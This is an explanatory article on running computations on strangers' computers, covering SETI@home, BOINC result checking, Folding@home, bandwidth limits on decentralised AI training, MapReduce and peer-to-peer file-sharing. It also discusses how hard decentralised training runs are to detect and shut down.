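# Running software on other people's computers: from volunteer computing to AI on peer-to-peer networks

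## Running software on computers that other people own

Some computations are too large for one machine, so engineers split them among many. Usually a single organisation owns the machines and keeps them in one building. Since the late 1990s, some projects have instead used machines that belong to many separate owners, who donate them or rent them out, and connected them over the ordinary internet. SETI@home, an early example, used volunteers' home computers to search radio-telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. Several companies now train and run AI models on other people's computers too. In all of these projects, the owner of a program relies on hardware they don't control, and the hardware's owner runs somebody else's code.

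### Data centres, central servers and peer-to-peer networks

One operator buys the machines in a data centre, connects them and decides what they run. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the company Pluralis Research, says that AI training there relies on very fast links with a fixed layout, identical chips, and hardware that remains in place. The hardware still breaks often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours. But the operator has spare machines and can restart from a recent saved copy of the work.

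Volunteer computing runs on machines whose owners donate spare processing time, and a central server coordinates each project. The volunteer installs a program that fetches a job from the server, runs it, returns the result and fetches another. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) describes the software that most such projects use. The volunteer's machine starts every connection, so the system works behind a home firewall, and volunteers' machines don't need to connect to each other.

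Members of a peer-to-peer network deal with each other directly. *Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Architecture* (Camarillo, 2009), a survey for the Internet Architecture Board, defines a system as peer-to-peer if its members both provide services to each other and request them. The file-sharing system BitTorrent fits this definition because a computer that downloads pieces of a file also uploads the pieces it already has. Strictly speaking, SETI@home is not peer-to-peer, because only the centre creates tasks.

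A peer-to-peer network can still have somebody in charge. In the usage Camarillo reports, a "pure" peer-to-peer network keeps working after the loss of any single member, while a "hybrid" one needs some central entity. Even a pure network may have a central server that enrols newcomers. In the Agora system, for example, a node is one computer, or one group of computers under a single owner, that takes part in a shared computation. Nodes pass data to each other directly and none holds the whole AI model, but a single program called the Authorizer admits every newcomer.

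### Four problems

Whoever wants to use strangers' machines has to divide the work, move the data, check the results, and recruit or pay the machines.

A computation is easy to divide when its parts do not depend on one another. A project can cut a long telescope recording into work units, pieces that one machine can finish without communicating with the others, and send each to a different home. Anderson notes that a job which takes a fast desktop five minutes could take a phone a week, so BOINC lets projects make jobs in several sizes and sends the larger ones to the faster machines. Computers also join and leave while a computation is under way, which is called churn. Anderson and Fedak, in *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, measured an average lifetime of 91 days for a computer in SETI@home's pool in 2006. When the parts of a computation depend on each other,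 one departure can stall all the machines. Churn does little damage to independent work units, because the server sets a deadline for each one and gives it to another machine if no answer arrives in time.

Data moves more slowly over the internet than inside a data centre. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) puts links inside a cluster at over 200 gigabits per second, and links between distant sites at as little as hundreds of megabits per second. A central server adds another bottleneck because all the volunteers share its connection. *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013) calculates that if a project feeds 100,000 machines through a one-gigabit-per-second link, each machine gets 10 kilobits per second on average.

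Results need checking because hardware makes errors and some people cheat. BOINC's standard remedy is replication. Two unrelated computers do the same job, and if their answers disagree, a third does it too. This at least halves the useful capacity, so BOINC also records which machines have been reliable and rechecks those only occasionally. The method assumes that two computers that do the same job correctly will return the same answer, or nearly the same, and that few people cheat. Camarillo warns that with a large number of malicious nodes, an acceptable level of security "can easily become impossible".

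As for recruitment, volunteers pay for their own hardware and electricity, and the scientists pay for a server and some staff, which Anderson puts at about $100,000 a year for a typical project. Gray (2003), in *Distributed Computing Economics*, observed that SETI@home "paid" its volunteers with a screen saver, an appealing cause and competition between teams. Other systems pay money. *Gauntlet*, a payment scheme that *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) introduces, rewards people for useful contributions to the training of a language model. That run was permissionless, meaning that anyone who met the technical requirements could join without prior approval of their identity. Payment makes checking harder, because a node that can get paid for fake work has a reason to fake it. (Volunteers did some of this too, for nothing more than points on a leader board.)

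### Computing time against transfer time

Whether a job suits the internet depends largely on one ratio: the time a node spends computing, divided by the time it spends moving the data which that computing requires. If a job needs $C$ arithmetic operations and $D$ bits of data, and the node does $S$ operations per second over a link that carries $B$ bits per second, then

$$r = \frac{C/S}{D/B} = \frac{C \cdot B}{D \cdot S}$$

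A hypothetical home computer has a link that carries one megabyte per second. One job requires a 10-megabyte download and 10,000 seconds of computing, a little under three hours. A second job requires the same amount of computing, but after every second of it the computer must exchange a 1,000-megabyte file with the other participants before continuing. The last row of the table shows the second job in a data centre, where the link is 10,000 times as fast.

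| Job | Computing per exchange | Data per exchange | Transfer time | Ratio | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small file, home link | 10,000 s | 10 MB | 10 s | 1,000 | under 3 hours |
| Large file every second, home link | 1 s | 1,000 MB | 1,000 s | 0.001 | about 116 days |
| Large file every second, data-centre link | 1 s | 1,000 MB | 0.1 s | 10 | about 3 hours |

The home computer does the small-file job about as well as a data centre would. On the other job, it sits idle 99.9% of the time, and adding more home computers does not help because each would sit idle too.

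Real jobs differ as widely as the invented ones. By Gray's account, SETI@home computed for 12 hours on half a megabyte. Gray made the comparison in money rather than time, and found that at 2003 prices sending work away broke even at about a minute of computing per megabyte. SETI@home exceeded that by a factor of more than a thousand. He also described a simulation of a crack spreading through a mechanical part, which took in 100 megabytes, put out 10 gigabytes and ran for more than seven processor-years. That is plenty of computing for the data, but the simulation needed a tightly connected cluster because the processors had to exchange results throughout. The $D$ in the formula therefore has to include traffic between nodes as well as the input and output files.

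A faster processor makes the ratio worse. Anderson and Fedak considered a 2006 computer that did a billion operations per second and had a one-megabit-per-second link. It could download 450 megabytes an hour, so a job that needed 450 megabytes for each hour of computing would keep both the processor and the link fully busy ($r = 1$). If the processor were twice as fast, the same job would leave it idle half the time. Chips for AI are many thousands of times faster than that computer, and home connections have not improved nearly as much.

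### How a neural network learns and answers

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions, arranged in layers. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, also called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. The language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its last layer produces a probability for each token that might come next.

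Training is the search for good weights, and it proceeds in steps. In each step, the computer runs a batch of text through the layers (the forward pass) and compares the network's predictions with the tokens that really came next. It then works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would affect the error (the backward pass). The result is the gradient, a list of small corrections with one entry per weight, so it is about as large as the model. The computer applies the corrections and begins the next step with the new weights, so the steps have to happen in order. A large run has many steps. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates around 235,000 for the Chinese model DeepSeek v3.

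The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it takes. For each token, the forward pass takes about two FLOP per weight, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four, for a total of six. Training a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens of text therefore takes about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. A machine's speed is the number of operations it does each second, or FLOP/s. A machine that sustained $10^{14}$ FLOP/s would need about 19 years for that run, so developers have to split it across machines.

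The simplest way to split it is data parallelism. Every node holds a complete copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own share of the batch; then the nodes average their gradients, and each applies the same correction, so that the copies stay identical. This is the bad job from the table. Avraham and colleagues point out that the usual method of averaging sends roughly twice the size of the gradient over each participant's link at every step. For a model with 8.6 billion weights, at four bytes per number, that comes to nearly 70 gigabytes, or about half an hour on a 300-megabit connection. A step in a data centre takes less than a second. (Many homes have much less than 300 megabits for uploads: Epoch AI takes 60 as typical.)

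Data parallelism also requires every node to have enough memory for the entire model, which rules out most home computers once models get large. Pipeline parallelism reduces the memory each node needs by giving it only some of the layers. A node receives the results of the layers before its own, runs its layers and sends the results to the next node. In the backward pass, corrections travel the other way. The nodes therefore depend on each other within a single step, and Avraham and colleagues put the traffic at hundreds of megabits for each small portion of a batch. Neither method works over home connections in its ordinary form. Researchers have since reduced the traffic enough for Avraham and colleagues to train their 8.6-billion-weight model with 330 contributor nodes, most of them on consumer hardware.

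Running a finished model to get answers from it is called inference. It needs only the forward pass and doesn't change the weights, so the nodes have no gradients to exchange. Users' questions are independent of each other, so they make good work units if the model fits on one node. Otherwise, the nodes must again split the layers among them. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token has to pass through every node before the next can start. With five nodes and a delay of a tenth of a second at each hop, the network alone adds half a second per token.

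### Who can get hurt

The most obvious risk is to the machine's owner, since a stranger's program could steal files or damage the computer. BOINC's developers consider both deliberate abuse by a project and accidents, such as a faulty program that deletes files. BOINC runs each program under a user account that cannot access the owner's files, and it accepts only programs that carry the project's digital signature. Anderson recommends that projects keep the signing key on a computer that is never connected to a network, so that a hacker who takes over the server still cannot send malware to the volunteers.

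A participant may return false results or copy material that the program's owner wants to keep private. AI increases both risks. Under data parallelism, every participant holds a complete copy of the weights and could keep it. Replication is also hard to use as a check on training, because honest nodes working on different data should produce different gradients. *SENTINEL* (2026), a study of attacks on pipeline-parallel training, argues that paid training among strangers "critically hinges" on whether the nodes are honest.

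Running software on other people's computers can also harm people outside the arrangement. Camarillo mentions botnets, networks of hijacked computers that send spam or flood websites with traffic. The targets of these attacks own neither the program nor the machines, and they cannot decline to take part. Most of the protections above do nothing for them, since a barrier that keeps a program away from its host's files may not stop it from attacking someone else over the network. If the program's owner and the machine's owner are both content with a harmful program, it falls to someone outside the arrangement to notice it and intervene.

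### Who can see it, and who can stop it

The two remaining questions about any such computation are who can see it and who can stop it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) discusses them for AI as "detectability" and "shutdownability".

Large training runs in a data centre are fairly easy to detect and stop. The largest already drew well over 100 megawatts when Kryś and colleagues wrote, which is hard to hide, and the operator can turn the machines off, or be ordered to. In volunteer computing, the people who run the server know which machines have which jobs and can stop handing out new ones, while each volunteer can see and stop only the work on their own machine. In a pure peer-to-peer network, everyone is in the volunteer's position. Owners can withdraw their machines, but the rest of the network reorganises and carries on. *Hardware-Level Governance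 of AI Compute* (2026) calls this a "no off-switch problem" because a regulator has no single point of control to act on.

How decentralised existing systems are depends partly on the definition. Kryś and colleagues use "distributed training" for a run that one organisation coordinates across several distant sites, and "decentralised training" for a run on community machines with no central coordinator. In 2025 they acknowledged that no training protocol was yet fully decentralised. Under a looser definition, which fits the actual runs better, training is decentralised if the machines belong to many parties and are connected over the ordinary internet, with or without a central coordinator.

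Agora still has a gatekeeper, since Pluralis could have its Authorizer turn newcomers away. Yet according to Avraham and colleagues, the training nodes can train a model by themselves, and the central services make coordination easier and keep out tampered software. If that is right, a group of people who trusted each other could probably do without the gatekeeper, while a network open to strangers would need another way to keep saboteurs out. Anyone can watch the run on a public dashboard, but the dashboard gives them no way to stop it.

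## Volunteer computing, 1996 to 2020

The first projects to use donated home computers started in 1996 and 1997, and both worked on problems that split into independent pieces. GIMPS, the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, looks for prime numbers of the form $2^p - 1$. Each candidate $p$ needs a long test, which can run independently of the others. The other project, distributed.net, attacked ciphers by trying all the keys. It became famous in 1997, when thousands of volunteers' computers solved a code-breaking challenge from the security company RSA (Sarmenta, *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*). The key was 56 bits long, so there were $2^{56}$ possibilities, about 72 quadrillion. The organisers only had to give each volunteer a different range of keys and wait for somebody to report a match.

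SETI@home had much wider appeal. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it on 17 May 1999, according to *Status of the UC-Berkeley SETI Efforts* (2011). About a year of worldwide press coverage brought in roughly a million active participants at the peak, according to the paper *SETI@home* (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025). *HEP@Home*, a paper on volunteer computing for particle physics, puts SETI@home's speed in its early years at 60 trillion operations per second, five times that of a large supercomputer.

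Once the coverage ended, the number of volunteers slowly fell. The team tried to keep people with leader boards, volunteer teams and message boards. This worked very well for some volunteers, who bought computers with several graphics processors (GPUs) just to run SETI@home. Others answered newcomers' questions or rewrote parts of the program to make it faster. Between 2006 and 2020 the number of active computers dropped from 350,000 to 140,000, but the project's computing speed rose from about 100 trillion to 600 trillion operations per second because each computer had become much faster.

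### One work unit, from telescope to result

For most of its run, SETI@home recorded signals from the Arecibo dish in Puerto Rico, wherever other astronomers pointed it. It recorded a band 2.5 megahertz wide around 1.42 gigahertz. Hydrogen emits radio waves near that frequency, so the team reasoned that astronomers on other planets would be listening there too. The equipment took 2.5 million samples per second and stored each in two bits, and staff shipped the full disks to Berkeley.

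There, a program called the splitter divided the band into 256 narrower bands and cut each into 107-second stretches, called work units. Neighbouring stretches overlapped by about 20 seconds. A fixed point in the sky usually took about 13 seconds to cross the telescope's view, so the overlap ensured that at least one work unit would contain a whole signal from it.

Each work unit held $2^{20}$ samples, a little over a million, which took up 262 kilobytes at two bits per sample. The team later switched to four bits to lose less detail, which raised the size to 524 kilobytes. The project usually sent the data in a text-like encoding that added about a third, so the download was roughly 350 kilobytes before the switch and 700 after it.

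Such a small amount of data could occupy a computer for hours because nobody knew how a transmitter would be moving. If the transmitter was on a rotating planet, its acceleration would make the signal's frequency drift, much as a siren's pitch changes when an ambulance passes. The program therefore tried as many as 123,000 drift rates. For each one, it removed the assumed drift from the data and searched again for steady tones, pulses and repeating patterns. It then sent back a list of up to 30 detections. It also returned the best candidate of each type, even if that was too weak to count, so that the server had something to check when a work unit contained no detections.

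Gray's figures were 12 hours of computing for half a megabyte of data. A dial-up modem at 56 kilobits per second would download that data in 71 seconds, so computing took about 600 times as long as the transfer. In the project's later years, according to Korpela and colleagues, a typical Windows computer needed 8,229 seconds for a work unit on its ordinary processor, and 548 seconds with the most widely used GPU version of the program. If that GPU's owner had a 10-megabit connection, 700 kilobytes took about half a second to arrive. Computing then took nearly 1,000 times as long as the transfer, so home connections had kept up with the faster processors.

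The server's connection had more trouble keeping up. A 100-megabit line can send 25 half-megabyte work units per second, enough for about 1.1 million computers if each takes 12 hours to process one. SETI@home saturated such a line and had to rent a gigabit connection. GPUs made the problem worse because they needed a new work unit every nine minutes. At 700 kilobytes per unit, even a full gigabit connection can supply only about 98,000 of them.

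These limits affected SETI@home's search. SERENDIP VI, another instrument at Arecibo, analysed its data on site and covered 280 megahertz, more than 100 times SETI@home's range. But SETI@home could detect steady signals about eight times fainter, because it could apply so much computing to each piece of data.

### How BOINC runs a project

Volunteers had to install a new version of the original SETI@home program every time the scientists changed their analysis. With BOINC, which David Anderson's group at Berkeley began to develop in 2002, a volunteer installs one general program, the client, which downloads whatever scientific programs it needs. The volunteer can also sign up for several projects and decide what share of the computer each one gets. SETI@home switched to BOINC in 2005.

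The client keeps a queue of jobs and requests more from a project's server when the queue runs low. The request describes the computer's processor, GPU, memory and operating system. The server scans a list of about a thousand waiting jobs, skips any that the machine probably wouldn't finish in time, and picks the version of the program that should run fastest on that machine. SETI@home had 86 versions of its program. When a job comes back, one program on the server checks the result and another files it. By Anderson's account, a single server computer can send out hundreds of jobs per second.

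A job's deadline is often a few weeks away. The client normally runs projects in turn, but it also simulates its schedule and gives priority to any job that the simulation shows will be late. A long deadline lets slow computers take part, but the server has to store a job's files until the job is finished, so the deadline can't be unlimited.

Volunteers earn credit for their work. One unit is a day of computing on a processor that does a billion operations per second in a standard benchmark. BOINC gives credit only for results that pass its checks, which prevents most cheating but not all. A test for prime numbers, for example, nearly always gives the answer "not prime", so a cheat could send that answer every time without doing the work and usually be right. Anderson's remedy is to have the program also return intermediate numbers from the calculation, which nobody can supply without doing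 it.

To protect volunteers, the project signs each program file by encrypting a short fingerprint of it with a secret key, and the client checks this digital signature before running the program. The signature shows where a program came from, but a careless project can sign a faulty one, so the client also ends jobs that use more disk space or computing than the project declared. Some projects run their programs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only its own input and output files on the real one. This is a stronger barrier than the restricted user account, and it lets scientists submit new software without signing it each time. A hacker could replace the unsigned software, but Anderson considers the danger small because the virtual machine limits what the software can reach.

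If a project publishes its source code, volunteers who don't trust ready-made programs can compile their own. Some SETI@home volunteers did this to make faster versions. The team accepted results from these versions, which it had not written, and later adopted many of them.

### Catching wrong results

A wrong result may come from an overheated processor, a bug in one version of the program, or a volunteer who wants credit without doing the work. BOINC's basic defence is replication, in which the server sends out copies of a job until enough results agree to form a quorum. Results that agree are rarely identical, because different processors round numbers differently. SETI@home accepted two results as the same if their frequencies were within 0.1 hertz and their signal strengths within 1%. In some physical simulations, tiny rounding differences grow until the results look nothing alike. For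 these, BOINC sends all copies of a job to computers of the same type, which should give identical results.

How well this works depends on whether wrong answers match. Let $f$ be the fraction of machines that return wrong results, and suppose that the server collects up to three copies of each job and accepts an answer once two copies agree. A wrong answer gets through only if at least two of the three machines return the *same* wrong answer. Let $a$ be the probability that two wrong answers match. Then any particular pair of machines is wrong in the same way with probability $af^2$. There are three pairs, but adding them up counts the cases in which all three machines match three times instead of once. After correcting for that, the fraction of jobs that end with a wrong answer is

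$$\varepsilon = 3af^2 - 2a^2f^3$$

If the errors are independent, $a$ is tiny, because two broken computers will hardly ever produce the same wrong result. The table uses one in a thousand, which is probably too pessimistic. If dishonest volunteers collude to send the same wrong result, $a = 1$.

| Faulty machines | Wrong results, no checking | Independent errors | Colluding machines |
|---|---|---|---|
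| 1% | 1% | 0.00003% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.00075% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.012% | 10.4% |

When a fifth of the machines collude, replication only halves the number of wrong results while at least doubling the work. Requiring more matching results reduces errors further, but slowly. Sarmenta estimates the error rate for $m$ matching results at $(cf)^m$, where $c$ is between 1.7 and 4, and for $m = 2$ this agrees with the last column. A bug can have the same effect as collusion, because honest machines running the same faulty version will return the same wrong answer. Sending copies only to similar computers makes this more likely.

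Colluders can also be cleverer than the table assumes. BOINC doesn't send two copies of a job to the same volunteer, but several volunteers can coordinate their answers, and one person can open several accounts. If a group lies only when it holds both of the first two copies, it corrupts a fraction $f^2$ of the jobs, or 4% when it controls a fifth of the machines. That is less than 10.4%, but the group's lies never cause a disagreement that could expose it. Silaghi and colleagues report that a method for finding such groups can be quite effective in simulations, provided that most machines are honest.

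Replication also uses a lot of extra computing, even in projects where nearly everyone is honest. BOINC reduces this with adaptive replication, which checks reliable machines less often. The server counts each machine's consecutive confirmed results, separately for each version of the program, because some computers are reliable on their main processor but not on their GPU. Once the count passes a threshold, the server replicates only some of that machine's jobs, and fewer as the count rises. A machine that fails a check loses its trusted status until it again has enough confirmed results. At SETI@home, adaptive replication reduced the share of computing used for checking from half to a few percent.

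Anderson argues that adaptive replication keeps errors low even if some volunteers are malicious. But a patient saboteur can return correct results until the server rarely checks the machine's work. If the server still checks one job in twenty, the saboteur can then get an average of 19 false results accepted before being caught. That is a lot of effort for a better place on a leader board, and much of the method's success is probably due to how little volunteers could gain by cheating.

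In Sarmenta's "spot-checking", the server rechecks a random fraction $p$ of the jobs. When it catches a machine returning a wrong result, it discards all of that machine's results and bans it. If $p$ is 10%, 5% of the machines are dishonest and each machine does 50 jobs, his formula gives an upper limit of about 0.4% on the average error rate, and the computation takes 11% longer. If saboteurs can evade the ban by leaving after ten jobs and returning under new names, the limit rises to 5%, the same as with no checking.

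Combining the two ideas works much better than either alone. Sarmenta's "credibility" method estimates how likely each result is to be correct, based on the number of matching copies and the records of the machines that sent them, and requests more copies until the estimate is high enough. Sarmenta simulated 200 machines, a fifth of them saboteurs. Reducing errors to one wrong result in a million would have taken more than 32 times the work of running each job once with ordinary voting, but only about three times with the credibility method. A variant that also used the votes as spot-checks took about 2.5 times the work, even without banning any machines.

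### Folding@home in 2020

Folding@home, founded in 2000, simulates how proteins move. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic it began simulating the proteins of the new coronavirus, and in less than three months it grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) puts its peak speed at $1.01 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s, from about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores. This was five times the peak of Summit, then the fastest conventional supercomputer.

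Zimmerman and colleagues estimated this figure by counting the devices that took part during a three-day window and multiplying by an assumed speed for each. They deliberately set the speeds low, treating every device as slower than a card from before 2015. The count on the project's own website was higher because it covered a longer window. Neither method measures how many devices were computing at the same moment, and volunteers could switch theirs off at any time.

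A protein simulation is hard to divide among volunteers' computers because it runs in tiny time steps, each starting from the result of the last. In 2000, simulating the folding of even a small protein could have taken a single computer thousands of years. Instead of one long simulation, the researchers ran many short ones from different starting shapes. Each short simulation is a work unit. The researchers combine the results into a statistical map of the shapes a protein takes and how often it changes from one to another. They can then start a new batch from the most interesting shapes. Volunteers' machines contact the server only at the beginning and end of a work unit, which takes between tens of minutes and a few days to compute.

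Altogether, the volunteers' computers simulated a tenth of a second of protein motion, whereas a typical study covers a few millionths of a second for one protein. The simulations showed the virus's spike protein opening much wider than experiments had captured, which helped explain how antibodies reach parts that had seemed buried. They also revealed more than 50 hidden pockets in the virus's proteins that a drug might bind to.

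Folding@home's $10^{18}$ FLOP/s is the combined speed of a million devices working without communicating with each other, so it does not show how fast they could train an AI model. At that speed, the computation for the training run from the previous section, with 10 billion weights and a trillion tokens, would take under 17 hours. But under ordinary data parallelism, each step would also need at least half an hour of transfers over a fast home connection. If the run had 100,000 steps, the transfers alone would take nearly six years, however many volunteers joined. Most of the machines also could not have held the model. Its weights fill 40 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the average BOINC computer in 2018 had 11.4 gigabytes of memory.

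### The end of SETI@home

SETI@home stopped sending out work in 2020, probably because more computing at home would no longer have helped much. The volunteers' computers had produced about 12 billion detections, nearly all of them noise or interference from sources such as radar. The remaining task was to sort them, and the team used a computing cluster in Germany to do it. The Arecibo telescope collapsed in December 2020.

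Anderson, Korpela and colleagues (2025) reported the results of the sorting in a second paper, also titled *SETI@home*. Their software removed the interference it could identify and grouped the remaining detections into about 20 million candidates, each a set of detections that might share one source in the sky. Experts reviewed the 1,000 or so highest-ranked candidates and kept about 200. The team then obtained 23 hours on FAST, a larger telescope in China, enough to re-examine 92 of them. By August 2025 the team had observed 80 of those 92, and no SETI project had made a repeatable detection of an artificial signal from the stars.

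Anderson and colleagues also measured the search's sensitivity by adding artificial signals to the data and counting how many their software found. The method was most sensitive to the narrowest signals, but it reached that sensitivity in only about 2% of the sky, because other astronomers were steering the telescope and usually moved it too fast. A few hundred thousand computers could not make up for that, and the paper's main advice for future surveys is to pay attention to where the telescope points.

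In December 2018, BOINC had about 200,000 volunteers and 700,000 devices working on around 30 projects, at a combined 93 quadrillion operations per second. SETI@home, its best-known project, has since left, and a sizeable share of those machines left with it, but BOINC has continued. Anderson had hoped that new projects would keep appearing and bring in new people, but the list of projects barely changed and the number of volunteers gradually declined. Starting a project cost a lot of money with no guarantee that anyone would join, and volunteers tended to stay with the projects they knew. Surveys found that most volunteers were middle-aged men who worked in IT. Intel, HTC and Samsung each promoted a version of BOINC under their own brand, but none of these versions brought a significant lasting increase in volunteers.

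When SETI@home's server stopped issuing work units, about 140,000 computers had no more work to do for the project. The source code was public, but the computers' owners couldn't continue without the Berkeley team, which had the recordings and the database of results and ran the only server that sent out work. GIMPS, distributed.net and Folding@home also depended on a central organiser. The people who ran each project's server could end the project quickly, and a university or a court could order them to do so.

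## Data-processing clusters, file-sharing networks and botnets, 1999 to 2014

In volunteer computing, a central server hands out the work and the volunteers' machines never exchange data with each other. Between 1999 and 2014, other programmers built systems without one or both of these restrictions. Engineers at Google let thousands of machines exchange data during a job, but Google owned all of the machines. File-sharing networks had no central server, but they only moved files. Criminals ran programs on millions of strangers' computers without the owners' permission, sometimes without any central server. The attempts to stop them are probably the best evidence available on how hard it is to shut down software that runs on many people's machines.

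### Counting words with MapReduce

In the early 2000s, Google's programmers often had to process more data than one machine could read in a reasonable time. Each program needed code to divide the data, move it between machines and recover from failures, and this code was often much longer than the calculation itself. *MapReduce* (Dean and Ghemawat, 2004) describes a shared library that handled these tasks. The programmer writes only two functions. The map function turns each piece of input into a list of labelled values, and the reduce function combines all the values that have the same label.

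Suppose that three machines each hold one short document, and the job is to count how often each word occurs in all three. For every word it meets, the map function outputs that word and the number 1. Two more machines do the reducing, one for words that begin with A to M and one for the rest. (The real system normally assigns words by a hash, a fixed calculation that turns any data into a random-looking number, which spreads the load more evenly.)

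| Document | Pairs for the A–M machine | Pairs for the N–Z machine |
|---|---|---|
| "the cat sat" | (cat, 1) | (the, 1), (sat, 1) |
| "the dog sat" | (dog, 1) | (the, 1), (sat, 1) |
| "the cat ran" | (cat, 1) | (the, 1), (ran, 1) |
| **Totals after reducing** | cat 2, dog 1 | ran 1, sat 2, the 3 |

In the shuffle, which happens between the two functions, each reducing machine fetches its column of the table from all three mapping machines and sorts the pairs so that identical words are next to each other. It then adds up the ones for each word.

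A program called the master assigns these tasks. It cuts the input into pieces of 16 to 64 megabytes, which gives it far more tasks than machines. Fast machines can therefore do more tasks than slow ones, and if a machine fails, many others can share its work. Google often ran jobs with 200,000 map tasks and 5,000 reduce tasks on 2,000 machines.

If the machine with "the dog sat" crashes just after finishing, it stops answering the master's regular checks, and the master gives the document to another machine. The work has to be repeated because the pairs were on the crashed machine's own disk. The replacement produces the same pairs, and any reducing machine that hadn't yet fetched the old ones fetches these. A finished reduce task doesn't need repeating, because its output goes into a file system that keeps copies on several machines. The input documents survive a crash for the same reason.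 If the master crashed, however, the whole job stopped and the user had to start it again. Dean and Ghemawat accepted this because one particular machine seldom fails.

They tested the system by sorting a terabyte of data on about 1,700 machines, which took 891 seconds. When they killed 200 of the 1,746 worker processes a few minutes into the job, the sort took 933 seconds, 5% longer. Slow machines caused more delay than killed processes. Near the end of a job, the master normally starts a second copy of every unfinished task and uses whichever copy finishes first. With this feature off, the sort took 1,283 seconds, including 300 seconds spent waiting for five slow tasks.

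In August 2004 Google ran 29,423 of these jobs, which used an average of 157 machines and had an average of 1.2 worker failures each. A later version of the article, which High Scalability's *Paper* quotes, reports that Google ran an average of 100,000 jobs and processed more than 20 petabytes of data per day.

### Why these frameworks stayed in data centres

The sort had 15,000 map tasks and 4,000 reduce tasks, and each map task could have data for every reduce task. The whole terabyte therefore had to pass between machines in up to 60 million pieces, or about 590 megabytes per machine. Google's machines had gigabit links and were less than a millisecond apart. Over a one-megabit link, the speed Anderson and Fedak gave for a home computer in 2006, 590 megabytes takes about 78 minutes, more than five times as long as the entire sort. Many home computers also sit behind firewalls that block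 incoming connections, so they couldn't easily have fetched the pieces from each other.

Some jobs shuffle much less data. In another test, Dean and Ghemawat searched a terabyte for a rare three-character pattern, and the map tasks had almost nothing to pass on. In a word count, each machine can add up its own words first and send "the" once with a total, instead of thousands of times. The input still has to reach the machines, but Google avoided most of that traffic by running map tasks on machines that already had the data on their disks. The search took about 150 seconds. Sending a terabyte to volunteers through a one-gigabit-per-second connection would have taken more than two hours.

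MapReduce also relies on the machines to report correct results. Like BOINC, it sometimes runs two copies of a task, but it never compares the answers. The master accepts the first report that a task is complete and ignores the second. In the word count, a machine that falsely reported a million occurrences of "dog" would have made the final count wrong. Google had little reason to guard against this, because it controlled all the machines.

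Google did not release its library, but programmers outside the company copied the design in Hadoop, an open-source project that began in 2006. Spark, which researchers at Berkeley started in 2009, keeps data in memory between steps, so it is much faster for calculations that use the same data repeatedly. If a machine fails, Spark rebuilds the lost data by repeating the steps that produced it. Both systems kept the shuffle and were meant for clusters controlled by one organisation.

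Data-parallel training has much the same structure as MapReduce, but it averages gradients instead of shuffling data. A MapReduce job shuffles once, while a large training run has to average gradients hundreds of thousands of times.

### From Napster to BitTorrent

Napster, which opened in 1999, let people copy music directly from each other's computers, but its own servers held the index of who had which song. Record companies sued it the same year. In *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), a federal appeals court found that the company was probably liable for its users' copying, partly because it could find the infringing songs in its index and shut out the users who offered them. After a judge ordered it to block those songs, Napster switched off its service in July 2001. Its tens of millions of users still had their music and the program, but without the index they could no longer use it to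 find songs on each other's computers.

Gnutella, released in 2000, had no index. A user's program sent each search to a few neighbours, which passed it on to their own neighbours, and so on for a limited number of hops. This is wasteful. If every node has four neighbours and forwards each search to the three that didn't send it, a search that travels seven hops produces up to 4,372 messages and still misses any file further away. But the lack of an index made Gnutella hard to shut down. In 2010 an American court ordered the company behind LimeWire, the best-known Gnutella program, to stop distributing it, but people could still use other programs to reach the network.

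A distributed hash table finds data without an index server or a flood of messages. In the version Maymounkov and Mazières proposed in *Kademlia* (2002), every node picks a random 160-digit binary number as its ID. Every file gets a key of the same length, which can be a hash of the file. The nodes whose IDs are closest to the key store the record of who has the file, so anyone who knows the key can work out where the record should be.

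"Closest" has a special meaning here. To find the distance between two numbers, Kademlia compares them digit by digit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, an operation called exclusive or (XOR). It then reads the result as an ordinary binary number:

$$d(x, y) = x \oplus y$$

For example, 0011 and 1101 differ in their first three digits, so the distance is 1110, or 14. A difference in an earlier digit adds more to the distance, so two numbers are close if they begin with the same digits.

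Each node keeps a separate list of contacts for each range of distances. With four-digit numbers, one list has nodes whose first digit differs from the node's own, the next has nodes that share the first digit but not the second, and so on. A node therefore knows most of its close neighbours and only a few distant nodes. Suppose that node 0011 wants the file with key 1101, and that no node has that number, the nearest being 1100.

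| Node | Distance from key 1101 | Closer contact on its lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0011 (the searcher) | 1110 = 14 | 1000 |
| 1000 | 0101 = 5 | 1111 |
| 1111 | 0010 = 2 | 1100 |
| 1100 | 0001 = 1 | none; it has the record |

The searcher contacts 1000, which sends it the address of 1111, which sends it the address of 1100. Each step matches at least one more leading digit of the target, which roughly halves the distance. A search of a network of $n$ nodes therefore takes about $\log_2 n$ steps, or 20 for a million nodes. Maymounkov and Mazières's own program matched five digits at a time, which reduces the 20 steps to about four. It could also query several nodes at once, so that a failed node wouldn't delay the search.

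To cope with churn, Kademlia stores each record on several nodes, for example 20, and republishes it every hour. In measurements of Gnutella, even the newest nodes had about an even chance of staying for another hour, and nodes that had been online longer were more likely to stay. If nodes leave independently, the chance that all 20 disappear within an hour is at most $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. A power cut or network failure could disconnect many nodes at once, but node IDs are random, so the 20 are unlikely to all be in the same place.

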